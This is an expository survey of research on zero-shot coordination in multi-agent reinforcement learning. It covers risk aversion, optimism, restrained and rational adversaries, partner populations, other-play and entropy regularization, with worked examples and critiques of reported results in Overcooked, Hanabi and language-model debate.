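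An obvious remedy is to make the agents robust to such noise. Ganguly and colleagues show that this backfires if the agents become averse to risk in their returns. They start from the entropic value-at-risk, a worst-case average over distributions near the expected one, and approximate it as the mean payoff minus β times the standard deviation. A higher β means more caution. Let the payoffs be c when both hunt stag, s for hunting stag alone and h for hare, and let Δ = c − s. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, the payoff for stag has mean s + qΔ and standard deviation Δ√(q(1 − q)). A cautious hunter is indifferent between stag and hare when

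s + qΔ − βΔ√(q(1 − q)) = h

Without caution, the hunter is indifferent at p* = (h − s)/Δ. Dividing the equation by Δ gives

q = p* + β√(q(1 − q))

For small β this is roughly p* + β√(p*(1 − p*)). Any positive β therefore raises the confidence that a hunter needs before it goes for the stag. (The formula in the paper divides the last term by Δ once more. That cannot be right, because the threshold would then change if one merely measured the payoffs in different units.)

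The same equation applies to the free-rider game, where the risky action is to wait, Δ is 1 and p* is 0.6:

| β | Confidence needed to hunt stag | Confidence needed to wait for soup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Suppose exploration lowers the partner's probability of hunting stag to 0.7. A risk-neutral hunter values stag at 2.8 and keeps hunting it. A hunter with β = 0.5 values stag at about 1.9 and switches to hare, although stag still gives a higher average reward. In the kitchen, if the partner works with probability 0.7, a cook with β = 0.5 would start to work, whereas a risk-neutral cook would wait.

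Ganguly and colleagues conclude that worst-case methods from adversarial settings are counterproductive in cooperative ones. Their proof supports this for the stag hunt, where the alternative to cooperating is safe but worse. The proof does not extend to public goods games like the kitchen, so it does not contradict the theorems of Qu and colleagues. The remedy Ganguly and colleagues propose applies caution to how strongly an agent learns from each outcome, not to how it values the outcome.

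### Cautious agents in a stag hunt

Gonzales and colleagues observed the loss of cooperation in a stag hunt that takes place over time. Two agents move around a 9 × 9 grid, collect resources and then interact, receiving the payoffs of the ordinary stag hunt. The researchers trained agents with different levels of caution, risk-neutral agents, and agents that computed a Nash equilibrium at each step.

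The least cautious of the risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag, and their team return approached 60. The most cautious settled on hare, with a team return near 20. The risk-neutral and Nash agents also moved toward stag, but their returns were in between. (In the experiments, a low τ stands for more caution, the reverse of the paper's own definition.)

The researchers then tested the trained agents with an unreliable partner. At each step, with some probability, the partner took a fixed action, such as moving in one direction, instead of following its policy. The most cautious agents kept most of their return at every noise level, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply. But the researchers measured each team's return as a fraction of its own return without noise, which favours teams whose return was low to begin with. A team that starts at 60 can lose two-thirds of its return before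 it does worse than a team that keeps all of its 20.

Caution lowered returns less when Gonzales and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Overcooked*. Agents with different levels of caution reached similar returns with their training partners. When the partner took the fixed action 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their return, while the risk-neutral, Nash and least cautious agents kept less than 40%. One plausible reason for the difference between the games is that a cook who cannot rely on its partner can still fetch onions and make soup, whereas a hunter can only give up the stag.

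### Optimism as the opposite remedy

If caution prevents cooperation in the stag hunt, a designer could try the reverse. Runyu Zhang, Na Li and colleagues do this in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their starting point is that conservative agents often end up in poor equilibria on cooperative tasks. They replace the imagined adversary with an imagined helper, who changes the partner's behaviour in the agent's favour and incurs a penalty for large changes. With the KL penalty, the agent's objective becomes

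max_p [ U(x, p) − (1/τ) KL(p, q) ] = (1/τ) ln E_q[exp(τU)]

Here a higher τ means more optimism. In their experiments on cooperative tasks, optimistic agents coordinated better than risk-neutral ones.

In the stag hunt, an optimistic hunter goes for the stag if its partner does so with probability at least 1/(1 + e^(2τ)). At τ = 1 this threshold is 0.12, compared with 0.5 for a risk-neutral hunter. Two optimists who start out hunting mostly hare can therefore still end up hunting stag together. But optimism lowers a hunter's payoff when its partner rarely cooperates. If the partner hunts stag 20% of the time, the optimist still goes for the stag and averages 0.8, whereas hunting hare would earn it 2.

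Ganguly and colleagues argue that optimistic methods are good at discovering cooperation but lose it when the partner's behaviour stays noisy. They do not test this claim on an optimistic method from earlier work, and the calculation here suggests the opposite, since an optimist at τ = 1 keeps cooperating with a partner who hunts hare up to 88% of the time. A method that is optimistic only early in training would lose this protection later.

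In the kitchen, optimism encourages free-riding. At τ = 1, an optimistic cook waits if its partner works with probability 0.48 or more, compared with 0.6 for a risk-neutral cook. If two optimistic cooks each expect the other to work half the time, both wait and nobody makes soup.

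## Training cautious agents with a restrained adversary

The games in the previous sections are small enough to solve by hand. In a task that lasts a hundred steps, each policy is usually a neural network, and a designer needs a training method that makes the network cautious about its partner. Qu and colleagues propose Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), which represents the imagined adversary in the risk formula as a second network that takes the partner's place during training.

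### Why the risk formula is hard to use directly

An agent's risk-adjusted objective is the lowest total of return plus KL penalty that any partner policy can produce. This minimum is easy to find in the free-rider game, where a partner policy is a single probability, but hard to find in a long task, where the policy is a whole network. Evaluating each version of the agent would require training an adversary against it from start to finish, and the agent changes thousands of times during training. The search can also get stuck at an adversary whose total is well above the minimum.

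The closed form, −(1/τ) ln E[exp(−τU)], avoids the search but is hard to estimate from play. Suppose an agent earns 10 in 99% of games and 0 in the 1% where its partner makes a particular mistake. With τ = 1, the formula gives about 4.6, and the rare bad games account for more than 99% of the average inside the logarithm. A batch of 50 games has a 61% chance of containing no bad games, and the estimate is then 10.

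SRPO instead keeps one adversary per agent and improves both a little at a time. This follows the approach of Mazumdar and colleagues, who treated the adversaries as extra players. Let x be the agent's policy, q the partner's current policy and p the adversary's policy. The agent maximises

L(x, p) + ε × entropy(x)

and the adversary maximises

−L(x, p) − (1/τ) KL(p, q)

where L(x, p) measures how well the agent does when the adversary plays in the partner's place. The agent's objective leaves out the KL penalty, which depends only on p and q. In a one-shot game this changes nothing. In a longer one it is an approximation, because the agent's moves affect which states come up, and so how much the adversary's later deviations cost.

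L is the standard objective of proximal policy optimisation. For each recorded step t, the advantage A_t estimates how much better the agent's action turned out than its usual play in that situation, and w_t is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Then

L = average of min( w_t A_t, clip(w_t, 1 − κ, 1 + κ) A_t )

where "clip" keeps w_t between the two limits. If an action was better than usual, making it more likely raises L, but only up to w_t = 1 + κ. With κ = 0.2, a common setting, an action with probability 0.5 gains nothing by going above 0.6 in one round. This keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the data. The adversary uses the probability ratio of its own actions and the opposite sign of the advantage.

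### One round of training

SRPO goes through these steps for each agent:

1. The agent plays with its adversary for a fixed number of steps and records observations, actions and rewards.
2. A critic, a network that predicts future reward, helps to estimate the advantage of each action.
3. The agent's policy takes a small step that raises the agent's objective.
4. The adversary's policy takes a small step that raises the adversary's objective.
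5. The critic takes a small step toward more accurate predictions.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat several times on the same data. The real partner does not appear in these games and affects the agent only through the KL penalty, which pulls the adversary toward the partner's current behaviour. The partner is also learning with an adversary of its own, so the behaviour that the agent guards against changes as the partner improves.

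In the kitchen with two cooks, suppose the real partner works with probability 0.9 and the agent always waits. The best adversary then works 77% of the time at τ = 1, 31% at τ = 3, and almost never at τ = 10. If the agent always works, its payoff is 0.6 whatever the adversary does, so the adversary gains nothing by deviating and copies the real partner. The adversary therefore deviates only to the extent that the agent's payoff depends on its partner.

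Training a separate agent and adversary for each player would take a lot of compute when there are many players. For four-player games, Qu and colleagues train two policy networks instead of eight, with one cautious policy that all players share and one adversary policy. They assign the adversary's role at random in each game. This setup also changes what the agents guard against, because in the original definition the adversary controls all of an agent's partners together.

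### What an unrestrained adversary does

In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary minimises the agent's return, with no penalty. This works well in games of pure conflict, where an opponent plays well by hurting the agent. But in a cooperative task, the adversary can usually do the most damage by sabotaging the task.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage. Its example is a game much like the one in which two players must say the same word, except that the second player has a third action that gives both players −1 whatever the first one says. An adversary in the second role always takes that action, so the first player scores −1 with either word and has nothing to learn.

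In other games the agent does learn, but it becomes too pessimistic. In the stag hunt, an unrestrained adversary always hunts hare, so the agent hunts hare too and never discovers that a real partner would have hunted stag with it.

Sabotage also appears in methods that use an adversarial objective to create varied partners. One of them, adversarial diversity, trains a population of agents to score well with their own partners and badly with the others, in the hope that they will learn different conventions. In Cramped Room, the smallest *Overcooked* kitchen, Lauffer and colleagues found that such agents scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with the rest. When the agents met the wrong partner, they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish. The low scores therefore came from sabotage rather than from different ways of cooking.

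Earlier researchers tried to prevent this by making games with the right and the wrong partner look alike, so that an agent could not tell when to sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues answer with a one-shot game in which there is nothing to observe. Both players receive the payoff in the table:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two sensible conventions are A with C and B with E. If the second player in the first pair switches from C to D, the pair loses only 0.1, but that player's score with a partner who plays B drops from 0 to −1. The diversity objective rewards this switch, although D is worse than C whatever the first player does.

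### Requiring the adversary to be rational

Lauffer and colleagues propose allowing only rational adversaries, meaning those whose policy is a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out D in the table above and the third action in the word game. The worst a rational adversary can do in the word game is say the other word, and an agent that trains against it learns to toss a coin, which guarantees 0.5 on average.

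It is difficult to impose this condition on a neural network directly. Their algorithm, rational policy gradient, gives the adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary tries to maximise its own reward with the manipulator, so it always has an incentive to play well. The manipulator tries to teach the adversary behaviour that lowers the score of the agent under test. In each round, a copy of the adversary takes one or more learning steps with the manipulator and then plays with the agent. The algorithm calculates how changing the manipulator would have altered the copy's learning, and therefore the agent's score, and adjusts the manipulator to lower that score. The real adversary then takes a learning step. It also trains a little with the agent, so that the two do not fail merely because they are unfamiliar with each other. After training, the designer discards the manipulator.

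With this change, agents from adversarial diversity scored 240 in Cramped Room both with their own partners and with the others. The kitchen evidently allows few conflicting conventions, which fits the tiny gap between self-play and cross-play scores that Gessler and colleagues measured there. But a rational adversary found a serious weakness in a self-play agent that scored 240 with its own partner. That agent's convention was for both cooks to circle the kitchen clockwise. When the adversary went counterclockwise, each waited for the other to move, and the score fell to 4.6. A cross-play table built from a few training runs can therefore leave out a competent partner with whom an agent fails almost completely.

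Lauffer and colleagues also used a game in which two agents collect red or green coins and score 1 if they meet with the same colour. The agents could not see each other's position. The attack in this test searched for rational partners with whom the tested agent would do badly but another agent would do well.

| Training method | Score in training | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.16 |
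| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training, rational adversary | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Training on the gap to a second agent, rational adversary | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The researchers estimate that the manipulators made adversarial diversity take about three times as long, when it already took about twice as long as it would without the extra agents. The algorithm also needs large batches of games because its estimates of how one agent's behaviour affects another's learning are noisy. There is no proof that the adversaries it produces are rational.

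Requiring the adversary to be rational prevents sabotage, but the agent can still learn to be too cautious. In the stag hunt, hunting hare is a best response to a partner who hunts hare, so a rational adversary can still hunt hare every time and teach the agent to do the same. Lauffer and colleagues report a similar outcome in the game of chicken, where ordinary and rational adversaries both force the agent to take its safest action.

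The two restraints also expose the agent to different partners. A KL penalty keeps the adversary close to the training partner's behaviour, so if that partner always walks clockwise, the agent may never meet one who walks the other way. A rational adversary can follow a different convention, but it will not imitate a careless partner whose behaviour is not a best response to any partner. Qu and colleagues discuss rational policy gradient but do not test SRPO against it.

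### SRPO in a kitchen and a chase

Qu and colleagues compared SRPO with independent proximal policy optimisation, in which nothing makes the agents cautious. Both methods had the same number of interactions with the environment and took about as long to train. The settings for caution and randomness differed a great deal between the four tests:

| Test | Caution τ | Randomness ε | Training runs per method |
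|---|---|---|---|
| *Overcooked* gridworld | 10 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Tag | 10 | 0.01 | 30 |
| Hanabi | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Debate between language models | 10 | 0 | Not given |

The gridworld is the larger kitchen from the first section, in which the team earns points for handling onions and each agent incurs a penalty for its own moves and collisions. It measures 5 × 5 squares, with two sources of onions and a pot in the middle. The agents don't have to plate or serve soup, so one agent can do the whole job.

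Each agent trained for about two million steps, and the researchers then paired all 60 agents in a cross-play table. Independently trained agents formed the checkerboard of free-riders described earlier. With SRPO, both members of each pair worked. SRPO agents scored higher than independently trained agents even when each played with its own training partner, and they scored about as well with strangers as with their training partners. When Qu and colleagues varied τ with ε fixed at 0.1, free-riding persisted at low τ and vanished above a threshold, as in the free-rider game.

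The gap between training partners and strangers is small partly because of how SRPO trains its agents. An agent never plays with its real partner during training, so it can't adapt to that partner's exact habits. The higher scores are stronger evidence because they show that the agents also do the task better.

A rough calculation suggests that the adversary in this kitchen gains most by free-riding at these settings, which would explain why it teaches agents to work instead of simply blocking the pot. If the real partner follows the logit rule, the adversary's penalty for an action that would lower the partner's reward by g points is about g/(ετ). Here ετ = 1, so the penalty is about g, and the adversary gains only from deviations that hurt the agent more than they would have hurt the real partner. Standing still does this, because both lose the team's reward but the partner saves the effort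 of walking. A collision takes 2 points from each of them, so the adversary gains nothing from it.

Qu and colleagues say that the KL penalty also makes training more stable than it is with an unrestrained adversary. They cite earlier work on such adversaries as support, but describe no run of SRPO without the penalty. Their experiments with different values of τ show that caution matters in the gridworld, but not how much of the benefit would remain if the adversary were unrestrained.

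In Tag, two chasers pursue a runner around two obstacles and share a reward whenever one of them touches it. Qu and colleagues trained the runner first, then kept it fixed while the chasers learned, so that the chasers' task stayed cooperative. Independent training produced pairs that scored well together, but one chaser often relied on the other. Scores dropped sharply with new partners, and dropped further against a runner that the chasers had not seen.

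SRPO's chasers scored slightly lower in training but clearly higher in cross-play, including when paired with a free-rider trained by the other method. They also did better against the new runner, even though the adversary in their training had only replaced the other chaser. Perhaps a chaser must learn to follow the runner in more situations when it cannot rely on its partner to cut off the escape routes. Qu and colleagues attribute the lower training scores to the structure of the task. Their theorem that caution raises the shared reward covers games in which the players' efforts add up, but the movements of two chasers do not add up in this way.

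### SRPO in Hanabi and in debates

The Hanabi test used a reduced deck with three colours and three ranks, so a perfect score was 9 instead of 25. Four players shared one policy in training. In the cross-play test, two players used the policy from one training run and the other two used the policy from another. Scores fell in cross-play under both methods, but they fell less with SRPO. The same was true in a two-player version.

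Strategic risk aversion probably does not explain this result. At τ = 0.01, the adversary is penalized heavily for even a small departure from the partner's policy. For any score between 0 and 9, entropic risk at this τ can lower an agent's valuation by at most τ × 9²/8, or about 0.1 points, so the agents were almost risk-neutral unless the software rescales the rewards. One possible explanation is that playing with a second network that differs slightly from the agent's own helps regardless of that network's objective. A run with a second network that merely copies the partner would test this.

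The last test used small language models to solve problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. Two models first answer a question separately. In each of two further rounds, they read both answers from the previous round and revise their own. A model has to learn when to accept its partner's reasoning and when to reject it. SRPO trains the model with an adversary that tries to mislead it while writing much as the real partner would.

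Qu and colleagues trained four models from the Qwen family, with 0.5, 0.6, 3 and 4 billion parameters. They then paired models of different sizes and counted a problem as solved only if both final answers were correct:

| Model sizes, in billions of parameters | Independent training | SRPO | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.605 | 0.622 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 0.651 | 0.686 | 3.5 |
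| 0.5 and 4 | 0.846 | 0.873 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 and 3 | 0.573 | 0.616 | 4.3 |
| 0.6 and 4 | 0.711 | 0.848 | 13.7 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.709 | 0.732 | 2.3 |

The best pairing had a relative gain of 19%, and the others gained about 3 to 8%. SRPO was ahead in all six pairings, which makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the pairings share models, so they are not six independent tests. Each of the smaller gains is also uncertain on its own. If the researchers used all 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set, the choice of problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 points, and differences between training runs would add to that.

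The researchers also paired each trained model with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had not been trained in debate, and measured only the trained model's accuracy. This accuracy rose from 0.378 to 0.405 for the smallest model, from 0.587 to 0.671 for the next, from 0.552 to 0.632 for the third, and from 0.901 to 0.917 for the largest.

During training, the models' accuracy before they saw each other's answers was similar under both methods, so SRPO's gains seem to come more from a change in how the models responded to a partner than from better problem solving. Their accuracy at the end of the debate was slightly lower with SRPO during training. This doesn't necessarily mean that caution reduced accuracy, because the SRPO models were debating an adversary and the others were debating a helpful partner.

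### Missing comparisons

Qu and colleagues compared SRPO only with independent training. They varied the amount of randomness in independent training and found that more randomness alone did not produce reliable cooperation with strangers in the gridworld or in Tag. They did not compare SRPO with other-play or with agents that had trained with a varied population of partners. The tests therefore show that SRPO improves on a method known to fail with strangers, but not whether it improves on methods designed for this problem. The agents also never played with people. Most of their partners came from other runs of SRPO or independent training, and people can behave in ways that none of those runs produced.

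The tasks also favour caution. An agent in the gridworld can fetch onions alone, a chaser can chase alone, and a language model can solve a problem without help. Doing the work is the safe choice, as in the free-rider game. Hanabi is different because players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints, but the caution in that test was close to zero.

A stag hunt would be a harder test, because there the safe choice means giving up on cooperation. The closest evidence comes from the stag hunt described earlier, in which the most cautious agents that Gonzales and colleagues trained settled on hare. Ganguly and colleagues also proved that aversion to risky returns raises the confidence a hunter needs before choosing stag, although their risk measure differs from SRPO's. Neither result is about SRPO itself, but both suggest that it would lose cooperation in such a game at a high τ.

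### Computing the equilibrium at every state

Gonzales and colleagues use no adversary networks. Their algorithm, RQRE-OVI, estimates the value of every joint action and applies the closed-form risk formula to these estimates. This is practical because the algorithm applies the formula one step at a time and does not have to average over whole games. With six actions per cook, the formula needs only the 36 joint values at a state and the partner's action probabilities.

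The designer describes each combination of state and joint action by a list of d numbers, called features. The algorithm learns a weight for each feature and uses the weighted sum as its estimate of value. One round has five steps:

1. Working backward from the last time step, the algorithm takes each recorded move and solves for the RQE at the state that followed, using the current value estimates.
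2. It applies the partner operator to obtain the value of that state, then the environment operator, and adds the reward from the move. The result is the target for that move.
3. It chooses the weights that best fit the targets, with a penalty on large weights.
4. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of joint actions whose features are unfamiliar, so that the agents will try them.
5. The agents play a game with the new equilibrium policies, and the algorithm records their moves.

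OVI stands for "optimistic value iteration". The optimism is the bonus in step 4 for joint actions that the agents have rarely tried, but the agents remain cautious about their partners.

Gonzales and colleagues prove that the agents' average regret shrinks as they play more games. Apart from constants, logarithms and errors in the risk and equilibrium calculations, the average over K games of H steps is at most

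B √(d³H³/K)

where B is an upper limit on the value of a game. The number of states does not appear, so the result also covers tasks with far too many states to list. But the guarantee takes a very long time to become useful. In their *Overcooked* experiment, d is 685 and H is 100, so the bound drops below B only after about 3 × 10¹⁴ games. The agents played 5,000. The experimental results have to stand without support from the theorem.

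That experiment took place in Cramped Room. The researchers wrote the features by hand, including some that measure progress toward the next step in the recipe. The algorithm fitted its weights to the most recent 500 moves. Because there were fewer moves than weights, the solution depended heavily on the penalty on large weights. Each version of the algorithm was trained only once, and the results average 200 test games per condition. Averaging over many games reduces the noise in one trained team's score, but it doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

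In self-play, cautious and risk-neutral agents reached similar returns, while agents that computed a Nash equilibrium at each state learned more slowly and scored lower. Gonzales and colleagues suggest that the Nash agents kept switching between equilibria. Two cooks who change how they divide the work from one step to the next will get in each other's way.

In the test described earlier, where the partner sometimes took a fixed action, moderately cautious agents kept much more of their return than risk-neutral and Nash agents. This is better evidence than the same measurement in the stag hunt, because the cautious and risk-neutral teams started from similar returns. But it covers only one kind of deviation. A partner that keeps trying to move in the same direction will often get stuck against a counter, so the test measures whether an agent can work around an obstacle more than whether it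 can handle a different convention.

Gonzales and colleagues also paired agents from different algorithms. With a Nash partner, moderately cautious agents earned about two to three times as much as the partner did, while risk-neutral agents did about as well as Nash agents. The risk-neutral agents had the same kind of randomness in their play, which suggests that caution made the difference. But both cooks receive the same reward for a delivered soup, so any gap between their rewards must come from the smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in the pot or picking up a plate. The cautious cook therefore did more of the work, but the team may or may not have served more soup.

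## Training with varied partners, random play or varied environments

SRPO trains each agent with a single adversary, which stays close to one real partner. A more common approach is to collect many partners and train an agent to do well with all of them. If the partners have policies π₁ to π_n, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises its average return,

(1/n) Σ_k J(π, π_k)

The solution is a best response to the set as a whole.

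### Building the set of partners

Fictitious co-play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a simple way to train with varied partners. The designer trains several pairs of agents by self-play with different random seeds, and saves copies of them early in training, midway and at the end. The final agent then trains with these copies, which no longer learn, and plays with a randomly chosen one in each game. Copies from separate runs follow different conventions, and the early copies stand in for less skilled partners.

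The result depends on which partners are in the set. In the free-rider game, each self-play run produces one cook who works and one who waits, so half of the fully trained partners work. Waiting earns 0.5 on average and working earns 0.6, so the new agent works even without any caution toward its partner. If fetching onions reduced the reward by 0.6 instead of 0.4, working would earn only 0.4, and the agent would wait. In the stag hunt, the agent hunts stag as long as more than half of its partners do.

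Varied partners don't help in the lever game. If the nine full-value levers are equally common among the partners, the agent scores 0.11 on average by pulling any one of them. It scores nothing with the tenth lever, because no partner pulls it. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues tried population training and methods in which each agent learns to respond to a simpler one, but none of these gave high cross-play scores.

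Separate training runs can also settle on the same convention, so the extra partners add no variety. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) lists several attempts to increase variety. Some rewarded partners for behaving differently from one another or more randomly. But partners can behave differently and still need the same help, as when a cook takes a detour to the pot. Later methods, such as adversarial diversity, were therefore designed to produce partners who need different responses, but they often produced the sabotage described in the previous section.

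Qu and colleagues object that building a good set relies on task-specific guesswork, takes too much computation for systems like large language models, and usually comes without strong guarantees.

### Average return, worst return and worst regret

An agent with a high average may still do very badly with one partner. A designer who cares about that can maximise the worst return over the set, or minimise the worst regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible return with a given partner:

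regret(π, π_k) = max_{π′} J(π′, π_k) − J(π, π_k)

Each of the three criteria can favour a different policy. In this invented example, a cook may be paired with an expert, a steady worker or a beginner. The cook can share the work, do everything alone, or share the work but take over when the partner falls behind. The middle columns show how many soups the pair delivers, and the highest number in each column is the best possible with that partner.

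| Policy | Expert | Steady worker | Beginner | Average return | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 12 | 9 | 0 | **7.0** | 0 | 4 |
| Work alone | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | **4** | 7 |
| Share, then take over | 10 | 7 | 2 | 6.3 | 2 | **2** |

Suppose there is also a fourth, hopeless partner, who blocks the serving counter so that nobody can deliver anything. All three policies score 0 with this partner, so their worst returns are all 0 and can no longer be used to rank them. If the third policy managed to deliver one soup, that soup alone would put it first by worst return. Every policy has a regret of 0 with the hopeless partner, because no policy could have done better, so the last column stays the same. The averages all fall by a quarter, so their order doesn't change.

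The choice of criterion also affects cooperation. Suppose the set consists of one partner who always cooperates and one who never does. An agent that maximises its worst return then works and hunts hare, as an extremely cautious agent would. An agent that minimises its worst regret hunts stag half the time, but it works with probability only 0.6, so it free-rides more.

### Letting the hardest partners come up more often

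In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) turned both worst-case criteria, lowest return and highest regret, into training methods. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all partners. In each round it measures the agent's return with every partner, raises the probability of those with the lowest return (or highest regret), and then improves the agent's policy with the new mix. In theory, no policy has a better worst case over the set of partners than the solution.

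The guarantee extends only weakly to unseen partners who resemble those in the set. Let d be the distance between a new partner and the nearest one in the set, defined as the sum of the differences between their action probabilities at the state where they differ most. In a game of T steps with rewards of at most ρ per step, the agent's returns with the two partners differ by less than dT²ρ/2. With 100 steps and a maximum reward of 1 per step, a distance of 0.02 gives a bound on the loss of 100 points, which is the maximum possible score.

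Villin and colleagues first used a prisoner's dilemma of three rounds. In each round, both players get 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player nothing. The set had nine partners with simple rules, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. Each agent did best on the criterion it trained for:

| Trained for | Average return | Worst return | Worst regret |
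|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | **8.54** | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Worst return | 7.69 | **3.00** | 9.00 |
| Worst regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | **3.79** |

The agent trained to maximize its worst-case return mostly defected. Its training mix had shifted entirely to the partner who always defects, so it never learned what to do when a partner cooperates. Something similar happens to an agent that trains against an unrestrained adversary in the stag hunt, although here every partner was a fixed and fairly sensible player.

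The second test was a cooking game in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners who differed in how much they cared about the other's reward and how strongly they disliked losses. They tested the agents with ten more partners from a separate run, in two kitchens:

| Trained for | Average return | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 151 | 34 | 327 |
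| Worst return | **196** | **66** | 266 |
| Worst regret | 172 | 65 | **248** |
| Self-play only | 117 | 7 | 368 |

The agent trained to maximise its worst-case return also had the best average return, even with the partners in its training set (267 compared with 210). A policy that maximised the average over those partners would have scored at least as high, so the agent trained for the average cannot have finished learning. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mix of partners sped up learning by acting as a curriculum. Some of the improvement therefore comes from faster training and not from the worst-case criterion itself. The results also rest on three training runs per method, and the regret version had to use rough estimates of the best possible return with each partner.

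### Generating partners that expose weaknesses

A fixed set of training partners can miss the ones an agent would struggle with. ROTATE, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, creates new partners as the agent improves. In each round it trains a partner with whom the current agent has high regret, together with a second agent that learns the best response to that partner. It then adds the new partner to all the earlier ones and trains the agent with partners picked at random from the collection.

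High regret alone would encourage sabotage, so ROTATE also rewards a partner for being competent, which means that some other agent can do well with it. In the simplest version of the objective, the partner maximises

regret + w × (best possible return with this partner)

where w is the weight on competence. Let V be the best possible return with a given partner and E the return that the current agent gets, so that the objective equals (1 + w)V − E. The most competent partner has V = V_max. Since E cannot exceed V, this partner reaches at least wV_max, and the partner that maximises the objective must do at least as well. If E_min is the lowest return any partner could inflict on the agent, it follows that

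V ≥ (w V_max + E_min) / (1 + w)

With w = 1, the partner's best possible return is at least halfway between E_min and V_max.

This bound applies only from the start of a game. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that cooks well but stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. The chef counts as competent because an agent that keeps its distance scores well with it, but once it has stopped in a narrow corridor, nobody can finish a dish. The full version of ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from all the states that come up in training. Lauffer and colleagues instead require a partner to be rational, but a rational partner could still sabotage the game in states that its own ideal partner never visits.

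Wang and colleagues tested the idea in a five-round game in which two players score when both choose heads or both choose tails, and either can end the game with a penalty. With regret measured only from the start, the partner was almost certain to end the game in over a third of the possible situations, whereas with ROTATE's objective it almost never did so.

The main tests covered the five original *Overcooked* kitchens and a game in which two agents collect apples on a grid, each with 9 to 13 unseen partners. ROTATE had the highest average score in five of the six tasks. The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where each cook has everything it needs to make soup alone. Training against partners who simply minimise the agent's return worked best there. This training did worse than every other method in Forced Coordination and the apple game, where agents depend on each other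 to score. This fits the contrast between the free-rider game and the stag hunt.

Training with more cooperative partners did not always improve results with unseen partners. In Counter Circuit, intermediate weights on competence worked best, while in the apple game higher weights kept helping.

### Other-play and symmetry

Other-play deals with arbitrary conventions without building a set of partners. It relies on symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a game's states, observations and actions that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. For example, the nine full-value levers in the lever game are interchangeable, as are the card colours in Hanabi.

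In each training game, other-play gives each agent its own randomly chosen relabelling. The agent then maximises

E[ J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)) ]

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the relabellings. Suppose both agents have learned to pull lever 3. After relabelling, each agent's lever 3 may be any of the nine, so they match one time in nine. The tenth lever has no equivalent, so it keeps its place and always earns 0.9. Training now leads to the tenth lever because it really is worth more under this objective.

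The same reasoning applies to hints in Hanabi. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that uses the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card". Other-play relabels the colours, so one player may see a red card where the other sees a blue one, and the agents cannot learn this rule. But they could learn that a hint about any colour means "play your leftmost card", because that rule treats all colours alike. Another pair could choose the rightmost card if none of the game's symmetries maps one position to the other. Other-play therefore removes only some arbitrary conventions, and the designer has to know the symmetries in advance.

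### More randomness in training

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, get a similar effect without knowing the symmetries. During training, they set ε, the bonus for random play, much higher than usual. Afterwards, the agents always take the action to which their policy gives the highest probability.

Their example is a game with three actions. Two players earn 2 if both pick A or both pick B, −2 if one picks A and the other B, and 1 if either picks C. Self-play leads to A or B, so strangers who learned this way average 0, when they could earn 1 by picking C. For low ε, training still settles on A or B. Solving the equilibrium conditions shows that these two solutions disappear at an ε of about 1.1, consistent with experiments in which the change happened between 1.0 and 1.2. Just above that level,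 each player picks C 45% of the time and A and B 27% each. This random play earns only 0.70, but if both players always take their most likely action, they both pick C and earn 1.

Caution has the same effect in this game. Suppose an agent is certain its partner will pick A but still guards against deviations within a radius r. It then values A at 2 − 4r, so it switches to C once r exceeds 0.25.

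Forkel and colleagues prove that every fully cooperative game has such a threshold. Above it, training ends at the same joint policy from any starting point, and that policy respects all of the game's symmetries. The proof assumes that agents store a separate probability for every situation and follow exact gradients, but neural networks do neither in practice. The bonus must also reward only the randomness of the current decision. If agents earned it for later decisions too, they might settle on a convention that leads to states with more options.

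The results in Hanabi were dramatic. The researchers used standard independent training and changed only ε, from 0.01 to 0.05 (0.08 with five players). Scores are out of 25:

| Players | Self-play, low ε | Cross-play, low ε | Self-play, high ε | Cross-play, high ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
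| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

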